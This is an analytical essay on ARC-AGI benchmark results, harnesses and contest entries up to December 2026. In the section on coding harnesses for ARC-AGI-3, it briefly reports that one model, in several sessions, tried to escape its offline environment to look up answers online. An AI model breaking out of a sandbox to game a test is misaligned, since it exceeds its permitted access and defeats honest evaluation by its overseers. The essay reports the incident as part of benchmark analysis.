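The maximum value of each ratio depends on how good the system is. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, so its score ratio could not have exceeded 1.18 (100 ÷ 84.6) even if it had solved every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. No system that scores above 50% on ARC-AGI-2 can have seen its score halve. HRM missed 59.7% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so its failure ratio could not have exceeded 1.68. When scores are near 100%, large differences in reliability barely change the score ratio, and the failure ratio depends on very few puzzles. Deep Think missed only about four ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its failure ratio would have been 3.1 if it had missed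 one more and 5.1 if it had missed one fewer.

A simple model explains both columns fairly well. Suppose an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is like five ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a row, and the solver has to get all five right. A solver with a success rate of s on ARC-AGI-1 would then score s⁵ on ARC-AGI-2. The last column of the table shows this prediction, which is within seven points of the actual score for each of the five systems built on large language models. Strong systems lose little under this model. A system that scores 96% on ARC-AGI-1 would score 82% on ARC-AGI-2, while one that scores 77.1% would score 27%.

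Five is the whole number that fits these systems best, so the fit alone proves little. Two later results that weren't used to choose it provide a modest check. Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which predicts 51% on ARC-AGI-2, and it scored 42.4%. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%, which predicts 93%, and it scored 95.8%. The small networks did better than the model predicts, probably because some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are easy.

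If the model is roughly right, ordinary mistakes on each step would be enough to produce the fall, without any special inability to combine rules, and a system that made fewer mistakes would recover quickly. Chollet and colleagues explain the fall differently, arguing that commercial models reason well only where their knowledge covers the subject. Neither explanation implies the same drop for every solver.

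### Why people did not fall

People's average accuracy barely changed between the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets. Even with the survey's mistaken figure of 77% for ARC-AGI-1, people's accuracy would be only 1.3 times as high on ARC-AGI-1 as on ARC-AGI-2, and their failure rate only 1.7 times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1.

The five-in-a-row model predicts a score of 8% for people, which is far too low. Perhaps people's mistakes are mostly slips, misreadings and giving up, which do not compound with each extra step. The selection of puzzles probably matters too. The designers kept puzzles that people had solved and removed ones that older AI systems had solved, which protected human scores and lowered those of some AI systems. The contrast is still good evidence that the new puzzles were harder for these AI systems than for people, but it exaggerates how much harder.

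### From 54% to over 95%

In a February 2026 post on its own solver, the company Imbue (2026) noted how quickly scores were rising. The best model had 54.2% at the start of the year and 84.6% by late February. Higher scores followed:

| System | Date | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | start of 2026 | semi-private | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's ensemble | February 2026 | semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
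| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | semi-private | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Symbolica, with Claude Opus 4.6 | by mid-2026 | public | 85.28% | $6.94 |
| *Think Through a Bottleneck*, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | mid-2026 | public | 87.8% | $3.98 |
| Imbue, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | by mid-2026 | public | 95.1% | $8.71 |
| GPT-6.2 | late 2026 | semi-private | 95.8% | – |
| Fields Model | December 2026 | private | 91.25% | about $0.21 |

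The three public-set rows come from *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026), which describes a solver that looks for agreement among many candidate answers. If no candidates agree, a ranking step chooses two to submit. The paper warns that models may have seen the public puzzles in training, so these scores may not carry over to hidden puzzles. This is less of a problem for the GPT-6.2 score from ARC Prize's own tests, which is the best evidence that commercial AI can now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2.

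Some recent papers make outdated comparisons between people and AI systems. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, from November 2026, still describes human performance as "steadily well above" that of AI systems. That is wrong for the average person, who solves about 60% of these puzzles.

Vahdati and colleagues also argued that commercial models narrowed the gap only by spending orders of magnitude more, but their own figures do not support this. Deep Think cost $7.17 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and $13.62 on ARC-AGI-2, less than twice as much. It also scored 30 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 and cost less. By December, the offline winner had passed 90% at roughly one sixty-fifth of Deep Think's price, although the winner's figure covers only the contest machine, not training.

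Better models probably account for much of this rise, as two solvers that write programs illustrate. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes Trelis's three months of work on one for ARC-AGI-2. The solver extended the method of SOAR, which had solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but it scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two puzzles out of 120. Imbue's solver, which also evolves programs, reached 95.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two solvers differ in much more than their models, including the puzzles and the computing they used, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the model, though it does show that writing programs was not itself the obstacle.

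### The four teams above 85%

Four teams passed 85% in the Kaggle contest, and Faisal names two of them, Chen's Fields Model and the runner-up, Tufa Labs. He credits the year's overall progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but does not describe any of the four systems or say which models they used.

That phrase is too broad to identify a method. NVARC, which adapted to each test puzzle, scored 24% in 2025, and AlexNot, which used only symbolic reasoning, scored 13%. The winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can examine them to find out what produced the scores.

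Nguyen and Trinh's entry finished development well below these teams, with a best semi-private score of 56.67%. But their paper reports the runs, including the failures, in unusual detail and shows how an open reasoning model can work within the contest limits.

### How the 56.67% entry works

The model is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router picks ten of them for each token. The model has 125 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion for each token, so it needs a lot of memory relative to its computation.

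Memory was the problem on the contest machine. The model's weights took up about 17 of the 22 gigabytes available on each GPU, leaving little for the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far. The first two runs on the hidden puzzles, with standard software and low reasoning effort, scored 8.61% and 6.11%. With better software and longer reasoning, the model scored 25.00%. Memory still limited the machine to about 19 attempts at a time, and a software fault that restarted long attempts also lowered the score.

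The team freed memory by deleting experts. They started from published lists that rank each expert j by

S(j) = average of g(x) × ‖f(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sends to it

Here g(x) is the weight the router gives the expert, and ‖f(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output. An expert with a low value adds little to the result, so removing it should do little harm.

Removing a quarter of the experts this way caused no measurable loss. On a set of difficult public puzzles, the smaller model got 87 of 246 attempts right, compared with 78 for the full model. Removing 224 of the 512 experts per layer lowered the number of correct attempts to 66. The team then replaced experts that were rarely used on ARC puzzles with more useful ones, and the number rose to 80.

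However, this version had become bad at writing Python. In a controlled test, 62 of its 165 programs would not run because of errors such as wrong indentation. Adding back eight experts per layer, most chosen for their role in writing programs, reduced the failures to 9 of 165. The final model has 296 experts per layer and can work on 56 attempts at once.

For each test grid, the solver then does the following:

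1. The model reasons about the puzzle at length and writes its rule as a Python program.
2. A checking tool runs the program on the example pairs and reports where the output is wrong.
3. The model can revise the program and check it once more.
4. The model gives its answer, and the solver also runs the program on the test input.
5. If a program reproduces every example, the solver can try it on the puzzle's other test inputs as well.

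In the invented puzzle, a program that merged cells only once would return 3 3 0 0 for Example 1 instead of 4 0 0 0. The report of this error would show the model that the merging has to continue. This is induction with feedback, as in Greenblatt's solver, but the model does most of the search in its reasoning and writes very few programs.

The score rose from 25.00% to 56.67% over ten scored runs. Most of these runs changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. For instance, one run added both the checking tool and faster software, and the score rose from 53.33% to 54.44%, well within the usual variation between runs.

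### What caused the rise from 24% to 91%

The contest machine and time limit were the same in both years, so more powerful contest hardware did not close the gap. Teams could still use more hardware for training beforehand, and they learned to get more from the contest machine. Standard software generated 164 tokens per second with Flash-Next, while Nguyen and Trinh's final set-up generated nearly 500.

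For the other possible causes, their experiments are the best evidence, because they used the same hidden puzzles and the same machine throughout:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training NVARC's 2025 model further on 1,920 real puzzles | 28.96% | 31.72% |
| Better scheduling for that model | 31.72% | 33.06% |
| Training Qwen3.8-27B on its own correct solutions | 26.81% | 28.19% |
| Better use of the twelve hours, with the same trained weights | 28.19% | 44.03% |
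| Switching to Flash-Next, with its own procedure | 44.03% | 56.67% |

The first two rows compare averages over several runs, while the others mostly compare single runs. Two runs of the same solver typically differ by two or three points, so the differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance.

A larger supply of synthetic puzzles probably did not close the gap by itself, because teams already had plenty in 2025. NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million samples from about 104,500 puzzles, most of them synthetic. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes more than 2.3 million synthetic puzzles for a model with about 200 million parameters.

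Nguyen and Trinh found no benefit from adding more generated puzzles, and one of their experiments suggests that this is because the model learns a generator's rules without getting better at ARC. After training on 36,000 puzzles from a new generator, NVARC's model solved 61.7% of fresh puzzles from that generator, up from 5.8%. On real evaluation puzzles, it solved 8 of 47 test grids, down from 9.

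This result leaves open whether better synthetic puzzles would help. In the team's main collection, each rule follows its steps in a fixed order, with no conditions that switch one rule for another. Every puzzle has a colour key, but the key always has the same form and defines the same six roles, so a model only has to learn how to read it once. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle that needs a key uses a new kind. Chen or Tufa Labs may have generated puzzles more like the real ones.

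The evidence that better open base models helped close the gap is stronger. After extensive work on the 2025 winner's model, Nguyen and Trinh averaged 33.06%, with a best run of 34.86%. With a 2026 model they reached 56.67%. Because the team, machine and hidden puzzles were the same, this is one of the fairest comparisons available, though the procedure also changed.

But a better model alone was not enough. Qwen3.8-27B scored 26.81% in an early set-up with long reasoning, slightly less than NVARC's older and much smaller model. It needed so many tokens per puzzle that the machine could not finish them all in twelve hours, and many puzzles went unanswered or got a forced answer.

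Flash-Next also made better use of long reasoning. With a limit of 48,000 tokens, it did no better than Qwen3.8-27B on the difficult public puzzles. With 96,000 tokens, it solved an average of 26 of the 82 test grids, while the trained Qwen3.8-27B solved 13. The extra tokens helped only a model that could keep making progress, and the 2025 teams did not have access to such models.

**Better use of the time limit.** The rise from 28.19% to 44.03% is the clearest result, because the trained weights changed only in how the team compressed them. The team put long first attempts ahead of second ones. It also changed the software so that the model no longer had to reprocess its reasoning before giving a forced answer. That software change alone raised finished attempts per hour by 38%.

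Whether checking programs helped depended on how the model was asked to write them. When it wrote the program in a separate request, it had to reread about 55,000 tokens each time. This used 1.8 of the twelve hours, and the score fell from 26.81% to 21.39%. Writing the program in the same request as the answer used only 4.5% of the tokens, and on the public puzzles it raised the number of correct test grids from 41 to 50 without losing any.

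Changes to training data can also lower a model's score. When the team added solutions written by other models to the training set and made further changes to the data, Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 44.03% to 29.03% with identical contest software. The team did not test why, but suggests that the added solutions had a different style of reasoning or that the new version needed longer to finish.

There is less evidence that a fundamentally new method closed the gap. AlexNot, which has no neural network, added only two or three points to NVARC's score. *ARCANA* (2026) reports a score of 32.5% for a multi-agent solver with 48 million parameters, which scored 7.5 points lower without test-time training. The 32.5% is impressive for a system of that size, and close to the 35.69% that Faisal reports for a 76-million-parameter model. But *ARCANA* wrongly describes NVARC as a LongT5 model, so its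 comparisons need some caution.

Given these results, the rise from 24% to about 57% most likely came from better open models and better use of the time limit. These results cannot explain Chen's further 35-point lead over Nguyen and Trinh. Chen may have had a better model, better training puzzles, a new method or better engineering. If Chen's code uses a language model, replacing that model with Qwen3.8-27B or NVARC's model would show how much of the score depends on it.

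### What remains of the fundamental limit

The strong version of the survey's claim is wrong, because whatever held back the systems of 2025 was not a permanent limit of language models. GPT-6.2, a commercial language model of the same general kind as GPT-5.2 Pro, scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. It misses about five of 120 puzzles there and the equivalent of one and a half of 100 on ARC-AGI-1, a difference small enough to be chance.

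The best reported scores on ARC-AGI-2 now range from 13% for a solver without neural networks, through about 36% for a small network trained from scratch, to more than 95% for commercial models. This spread is too wide to be explained by a single barrier that limits all approaches equally. However, the ranking does not show which approach is best in principle, because the systems differ enormously in how much computing and training they use.

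The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that every AI system in the comparison did worse on puzzles that combine several rules, while people did about as well as before. It is still unclear whether newer models have become better at combining rules or just make fewer mistakes on each step. Generating puzzles like the invented one could show which, because the number of merges in a row is easy to vary. If a model gets single merges right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it should get chains of five right about 90% of the time. A much lower score would suggest that the model has difficulty combining steps.

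## Interactive games and the software around the model

Unlike the grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-3 gives the solver no examples. The solver is an agent that plays a small video game and has to work out the rules and the goal from the results of its actions. The software around the model, called the harness, shows it the state of the game, stores its notes and carries out its actions. When the foundation released the full benchmark in March 2026, the best commercial model scored about 0.5%. By December one model had reached 100%, but the same model scored 70.3% with a different harness.

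### A game without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of up to 64×64 cells in 16 colours, which ARC Prize's *Game Schema* codes as the numbers 0 to 15. The agent takes one action and receives the next grid, or several grids if something moved across the screen. The grid does not change while the agent thinks. Each game uses some of seven possible actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The agent knows which actions are available but not what they do.

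In the public game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol to a target and has to make the two match. A new player has to discover both this goal and the rules. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the rules: touching certain markers rotates or recolours the symbol, each move uses energy, and a refuelling station works only once.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine rules from earlier levels. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from the others, and treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

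The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 private ones. The designers made the public games easier and deliberately left out many mechanics that appear in the hidden sets. A high public score is therefore weaker evidence than it was on ARC-AGI-2, where the designers had matched the difficulty of the sets.

### How the score works

The score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. If h is the baseline for a level and a is the agent's number of actions, then

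```
level score   S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²
game score    E = (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)
```

An unfinished level scores zero, and a game's score, E, cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished. The final score is the average of E over all games.

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions and the agent takes 30. The agent's score for that level is (20 ÷ 30)², or 44%. If this is the fourth of six levels, its weight is 4/21, so the agent gets 8.5 of the 19 percentage points available. If it matched the baseline on every other level, it would score 89.4% on the game.

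An agent can also earn extra credit by beating the baseline. The paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can score up to 1.32, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the level score itself at 1.15. Even with the lower cap, beating the baseline by about 7% on the other five levels would add 12 points, enough to make up for the slow level. An agent can therefore score 100% without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 100% as requiring that.

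Official tests stop an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The designers consider the effect on scores negligible because the level would be worth only 4% by then. But the effect could be large if stopping also ends the game, since an agent has to finish one level to reach the next. Suppose an agent takes 120 actions to learn the rules and finish a first level with a baseline of 20, then plays the other five levels at the baseline. It would score 95% without the cutoff and zero with it.

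Only actions in the game count towards the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* points out that an agent can reason and run code for any length of time without losing points, which favours agents that can simulate a game before they move.

### How people did

The foundation tested members of the public in person in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes, and a typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's article on the study gives 458 participants, perhaps because the foundation excluded some people who had rushed through games with little effort.

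In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2026) summarized the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% means only that, for each game, at least two of about ten people finished every level. In the foundation's records for the 25 public games, people fully solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried R11L finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35.

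In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The average on the hidden games would probably be lower, since those are harder.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the slower of the two middle results when an even number of people completed it. At launch, the baseline was the second-best result. The foundation changed it because a single lucky run could set a standard that other good players could not reach. Late levels still have few results. Only two people finished BP35, for example, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of their two results.

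### The 2025 preview

The foundation released a preview in July 2025 and ran a 30-day contest with three public games and three hidden ones. Tufa Labs won with StochasticGoose, which scored 12.58%. Its small image network learned by trial and error which actions would change the screen, so the agent tried fewer keys and clicks that did nothing. Blind Squirrel, in second place with 6.71%, built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that connected them. Both agents tried as many actions as they could to find a winning sequence.

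No commercial model scored more than 12.58% on the full benchmark until late July 2026, but scores from the preview and the full benchmark are not directly comparable. The preview used only three hidden games, and the foundation later changed the baseline and the cap. The full benchmark also penalises this kind of search heavily, since an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1% for a level even without the cutoff.

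### The offline contest

Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June 2026 with a very different agent, The Duck. ARC Prize's announcement describes it as a small language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that plays by writing and running Python in a live session. The harness turns the game state into Python variables. The model can view the screen as an image, as text or through a tool that isolates regions. It then reasons, runs code, takes an action and examines the result.

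The Duck drops its oldest messages when the conversation gets too long, but it can still keep some of what it has learned because a live Python session normally keeps its variables. Tufa Labs credited its gains to image input and better base models, and found that the agent performed worse with hand-made tools.

The second- and third-placed agents used another open model, Gemma-4-31B, which looked at pictures of the game and chose actions without writing code. The third, called forge, could also generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but its best run had all the extra features turned off. Its developer said that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

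Tufa Labs won the final contest with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. Faisal does not describe either agent or give the second-place score. Tufa Labs may have kept the Duck's simple design and replaced its model with a better one, which would fit the team's explanation of its earlier gains. Running the final agent with the June model would test this.

### Commercial models on the semi-private games

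The table shows the official scores on the 55 semi-private games. The standard harness gives every model the same basic setup. The provider adapter uses a company's own features for carrying reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by June | 1.5% | – |
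| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the Opus 4.8 score comes from Karten's *Continual Harness*. Faisal gives the standard and provider-adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's results table lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup. That score must come from the provider adapter, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows only that and the standard setup.

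Part of the steep rise comes from the squared formula. An agent that finishes every level with three times the baseline number of actions scores 11%, while one that uses 1.26 times the baseline scores 63%. Halving the number of actions can therefore quadruple the score. Some of the models that scored near zero may still have learned something about the games, though an agent that never gets past the first level also scores close to zero.

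### What the model keeps between moves

The standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. The launch prompt told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids.

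Suppose the agent in LS20 touches a marker on move 5, sees its symbol rotate, and concludes in its private reasoning that this marker always causes a quarter turn. Unless it writes the rule down, it has to infer it again on move 6. By move 60, it may also have lost access to the grids that showed the rotation.

The provider adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read. If the conversation becomes too long, the adapter replaces old material with a summary, a process called compaction. Neither feature gives the model any information about ARC-AGI-3.

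OpenAI tested these two features in July on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while producing about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says the model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two features, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

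The Decoder reported that this put Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If its improved score fell by the same proportion, it would be about 22%, below Opus 5's.

ARC Prize's September tests of GPT-6 Astra are better evidence, because they used the same semi-private games with both harnesses:

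| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning on each move made up for some of the lost memory with the standard harness, but hardly affected the score with the adapter. Unlike on the grid puzzles, it also lowered the cost in both setups, because the model needed fewer moves and each move requires a call to the model.

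The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, much more than people did. People tried about nine games per session, so the foundation paid them roughly $16 per attempt, or about $40 for each public game they solved. The semi-private games are harder, so each game people solved there would cost more, but probably not eight times as much.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of each game in its own compact notation, which it used to track the game and plan ahead. It used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

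### Letting the model search its history

Another way to preserve memory is to save everything and let the model look up what it needs. Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University built a harness that records every grid and action and lets the model search the record with Python, for example to find every time a certain key moved a certain object. Their paper on the method won first place in the 2026 paper track.

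ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists their agent at 50.2% on the public games. The foundation still used this harness as evidence against harnesses in general. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tested those harnesses on the full public set. With Claude Opus 4.6, the Duke harness raised the score on a version of TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on BP35 stayed at 0%. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games the developers had seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

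That conclusion does not follow from these two games. The developers had seen neither of them, so TR87 is a success on an unseen game, and BP35 is one of the two public games that the fewest people solved. If the 50.2% comes from the same version of the harness, the agent averaged at least 43% on the other 22 games, even if it was perfect on the three it was built for. The harness worked unevenly, but it clearly helped on some games that its developers had never seen.

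Memory and code are not always enough for a high score, though. The foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, to the games and gave it both, but OpenClaw scored only 5.2% on the public set in May.

### Writing the game as a program

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model turn its understanding of a game into a program. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a program that identifies the objects on the screen and predicts the effect of each action.
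2. The harness runs every recorded move through the program and reports any wrong predictions. The model revises the program and tests it again.
3. The model chooses a target, and a search procedure looks for a sequence of actions that reaches it inside the program. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the real result differs from the prediction.

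In LS20, the program might predict that the player's symbol will stay orange. If the symbol turns blue after touching a marker, the harness cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened. The model can then add a rule for that marker.

This is induction again, since the program has to reproduce all the examples. With P as the program, the test in the second step is that the set

{ i : P's prediction for move i ≠ the observed result }

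is empty. Unlike a grid-puzzle solver, the agent also decides which examples to collect. If two programs fit everything so far, it can choose an action for which they predict different results.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with ordinary coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, in which a model can also keep notes and run programs. All the scores are for the 25 public games:

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
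|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

They also removed parts of Schema and tested it with Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No program check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2% |
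| A description in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checks while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

Every part of Schema helped, but performance fell most without the check that stops the agent after a wrong prediction. In one LS20 level, an agent without this check assumed that it could use refuelling stations repeatedly. It took 42 more actions after the first sign of trouble and ran out of energy. Replacing the program with prose did less damage, so Schema's success depends at least as much on noticing mistakes early as on writing the rules in code.

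The 99.2% score replaced an earlier one reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the July announcement of Schema. The earlier score came from running Opus 4.8 first, repeating any game below 80% with Fable 5 and keeping the better score. The later result used only Fable 5. Schema also helped GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a different set of 21 games with hidden rules. At medium effort, the model solved 19 games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it solved 21 with Schema and 19 without it.

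Newer models may not need to be told to work this way. Jeremy Berman, whose ARC-AGI-2 solver evolved instructions in English, tested Claude Opus 5 in a plain Claude Code setup with one command for taking actions and a log of what had happened. According to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, the prompt contained no instruction to write tools. Opus 5 still wrote 269 programs, including code to read the screen in all 25 games, search functions for 23 and working simulators for nine. It scored 96.2% on the public games for $540, or about $22 per game.

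Berman ran the same setup with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, which scored 73.7%. Zeng and colleagues had measured 57.4% for the same model in Codex. Two similar coding harnesses can therefore give results 16 points apart, though some of the gap may be chance. In seven of its 25 sessions, Sol tried to get out of its offline environment to look for answers on the internet, which Opus 5 never did.

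All of these results come from public games, which models may have seen in training. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, warns that such a score shows only that the public set is saturated. Rodionov's own agent, which also plans inside a program, scored 99.0% for $400. The foundation made the same point by publishing an agent that only replays human solutions, and the community leaderboard lists that agent at 95.3%.

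### Should the harness supply memory?

The foundation's official leaderboard is meant to measure how well models handle a task that nobody has prepared them for. Its developers gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because they did not want to reward human ingenuity in building tools for these particular games. They believe that "future AGI systems will not need task-specific external handholding". Using the same setup for every model also makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models.

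OpenAI objects that no setup is neutral. It trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and Codex keep that reasoning available. A harness that discards it tests the models under conditions that most users never encounter. People in the human study could also remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, so the standard harness puts models at a disadvantage compared with people.

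The GPT-6 Astra results strongly support OpenAI on this point. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, yet it raised the score by 36 to 60 points on games the public had never seen. The low standard scores therefore cannot show that the model could not work out the rules. The foundation's case against game-specific tools is sound, but it does not apply to ordinary memory.

The standard harness is still useful because it measures how well a model selects what to write down for later. Claude Fable 5.2 does better on it than GPT-6.2 Astra, by 81.2% to 70.3%. With the adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.7%. For someone choosing a model for long tasks, the adapter scores would matter more if the product keeps the model's reasoning, and the standard scores would matter more if it keeps only written notes.

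Before the September tests, François Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes results from both setups. With the adapter, the leading models all score within three points of 100%, so only the standard harness still separates them clearly.

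## Whether a high score shows general reasoning

By December 2026, commercial models had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who concludes from such scores that a system reasons generally is relying on three claims:

1. The puzzles were new to the system.
2. The system solved them by working out the intended rules.
3. A system that can do this can also handle unfamiliar tasks of other kinds.

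Any of these can be false of a system with a high score.

### How well the hidden puzzles stayed hidden

Contestants received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 between 2020 and 2024, which *ARC Prize 2024* calls a significant risk. Teams can use these scores to fit their solvers to the private puzzles without seeing them. Suppose a team tries 100 small changes to its solver, none of which makes it better overall. Each change has a 10% chance of solving one more private puzzle and a 10% chance of solving one fewer. If the team keeps only the changes that raise its score, it will gain about ten points on those 100 puzzles but do no better on new ones.

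The organisers did not estimate how much of any team's score came from this. It cannot have inflated the scores of commercial models, which the foundation tests on the semi-private set.

For the less restricted leaderboard of 2024, the organisers used a rough check for overfitting: whether a solver's public and semi-private scores differed by more than ten points. The solver by Akyürek and colleagues scored 62.8% on the public puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, so it counted as overfitted, though its paper still won second prize. The rule works only if both sets are equally hard, which the organisers doubt, so the gap is weak evidence that the solver was overfitted.

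The other admitted flaw is that brute-force search could solve many of the puzzles. The entries in the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private puzzles, nearly all by this method. *ARC Prize 2024* describes 49% as a score that a simple strategy could have reached in 2020, which is too strong because the pooled figure counts a puzzle if any team solved it. A real entry would have had to pick the right team's answer within its few attempts. The highest score by a single brute-force entry, Agnis Liukis's 40%, is a better guide. A solver could therefore score up to about 40% on ARC-AGI-1 without doing anything we would call reasoning, and every contest record before 2024 was below that level. This kind of search falls well short of scores above 90%.

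### What the models already knew about ARC

A model may recognise the type of puzzle even when the puzzle itself is secret. When the foundation tests a language model, it sends the grids as digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" while working on a puzzle. ARC's display uses those colours for 3 and 6. A model choosing two of the ten colours at random would get both right about once in 90 tries, and a model that had never encountered ARC would have little reason to mention colours.

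Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data are well represented in the model's training. They worry about a newer form of overfitting that depends on knowledge, but they do not conclude that the model had memorised the hidden answers. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In the newer form, a model does well on new puzzles, but only because it has trained on a great deal of public material and the hidden puzzles come from much the same pool as the public ones. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with both grid versions, by accident or on purpose, and they say they cannot measure how much it helps.

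In the sliding puzzle from earlier, a solver new to the format would have to consider that the digits might be numbers to add or sort. A model trained on ARC-style puzzles can skip those possibilities and start with sliding, mirroring and filling, which greatly reduces the search. But people who see the puzzle as coloured squares on a screen never consider adding them either, so part of the model's advantage only matches what people get from the display. Familiarity with the rules the designers tend to use is more of an unfair advantage.

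This kind of overfitting is also hard to detect by comparing public and hidden scores, because a model that has learned the general style of the puzzles will do equally well on both sets. The small average drop between public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

A direct test would keep the puzzles' rules but change how the grids are presented. The foundation could send each grid with letters in place of digits, or with the cells arranged differently, and see how far the score falls. A second set of puzzles, by designers who had never worked on ARC, would show how much of the score depends on knowing the usual rules.

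ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to such a test, because its designers deliberately left many of the hidden games' mechanics out of the public ones. GPT-6 Astra still scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with the provider adapter. This is the best evidence that top scores do not depend mainly on familiarity with the public material. It isn't conclusive, because any company could have generated thousands of similar games for training after the March release.

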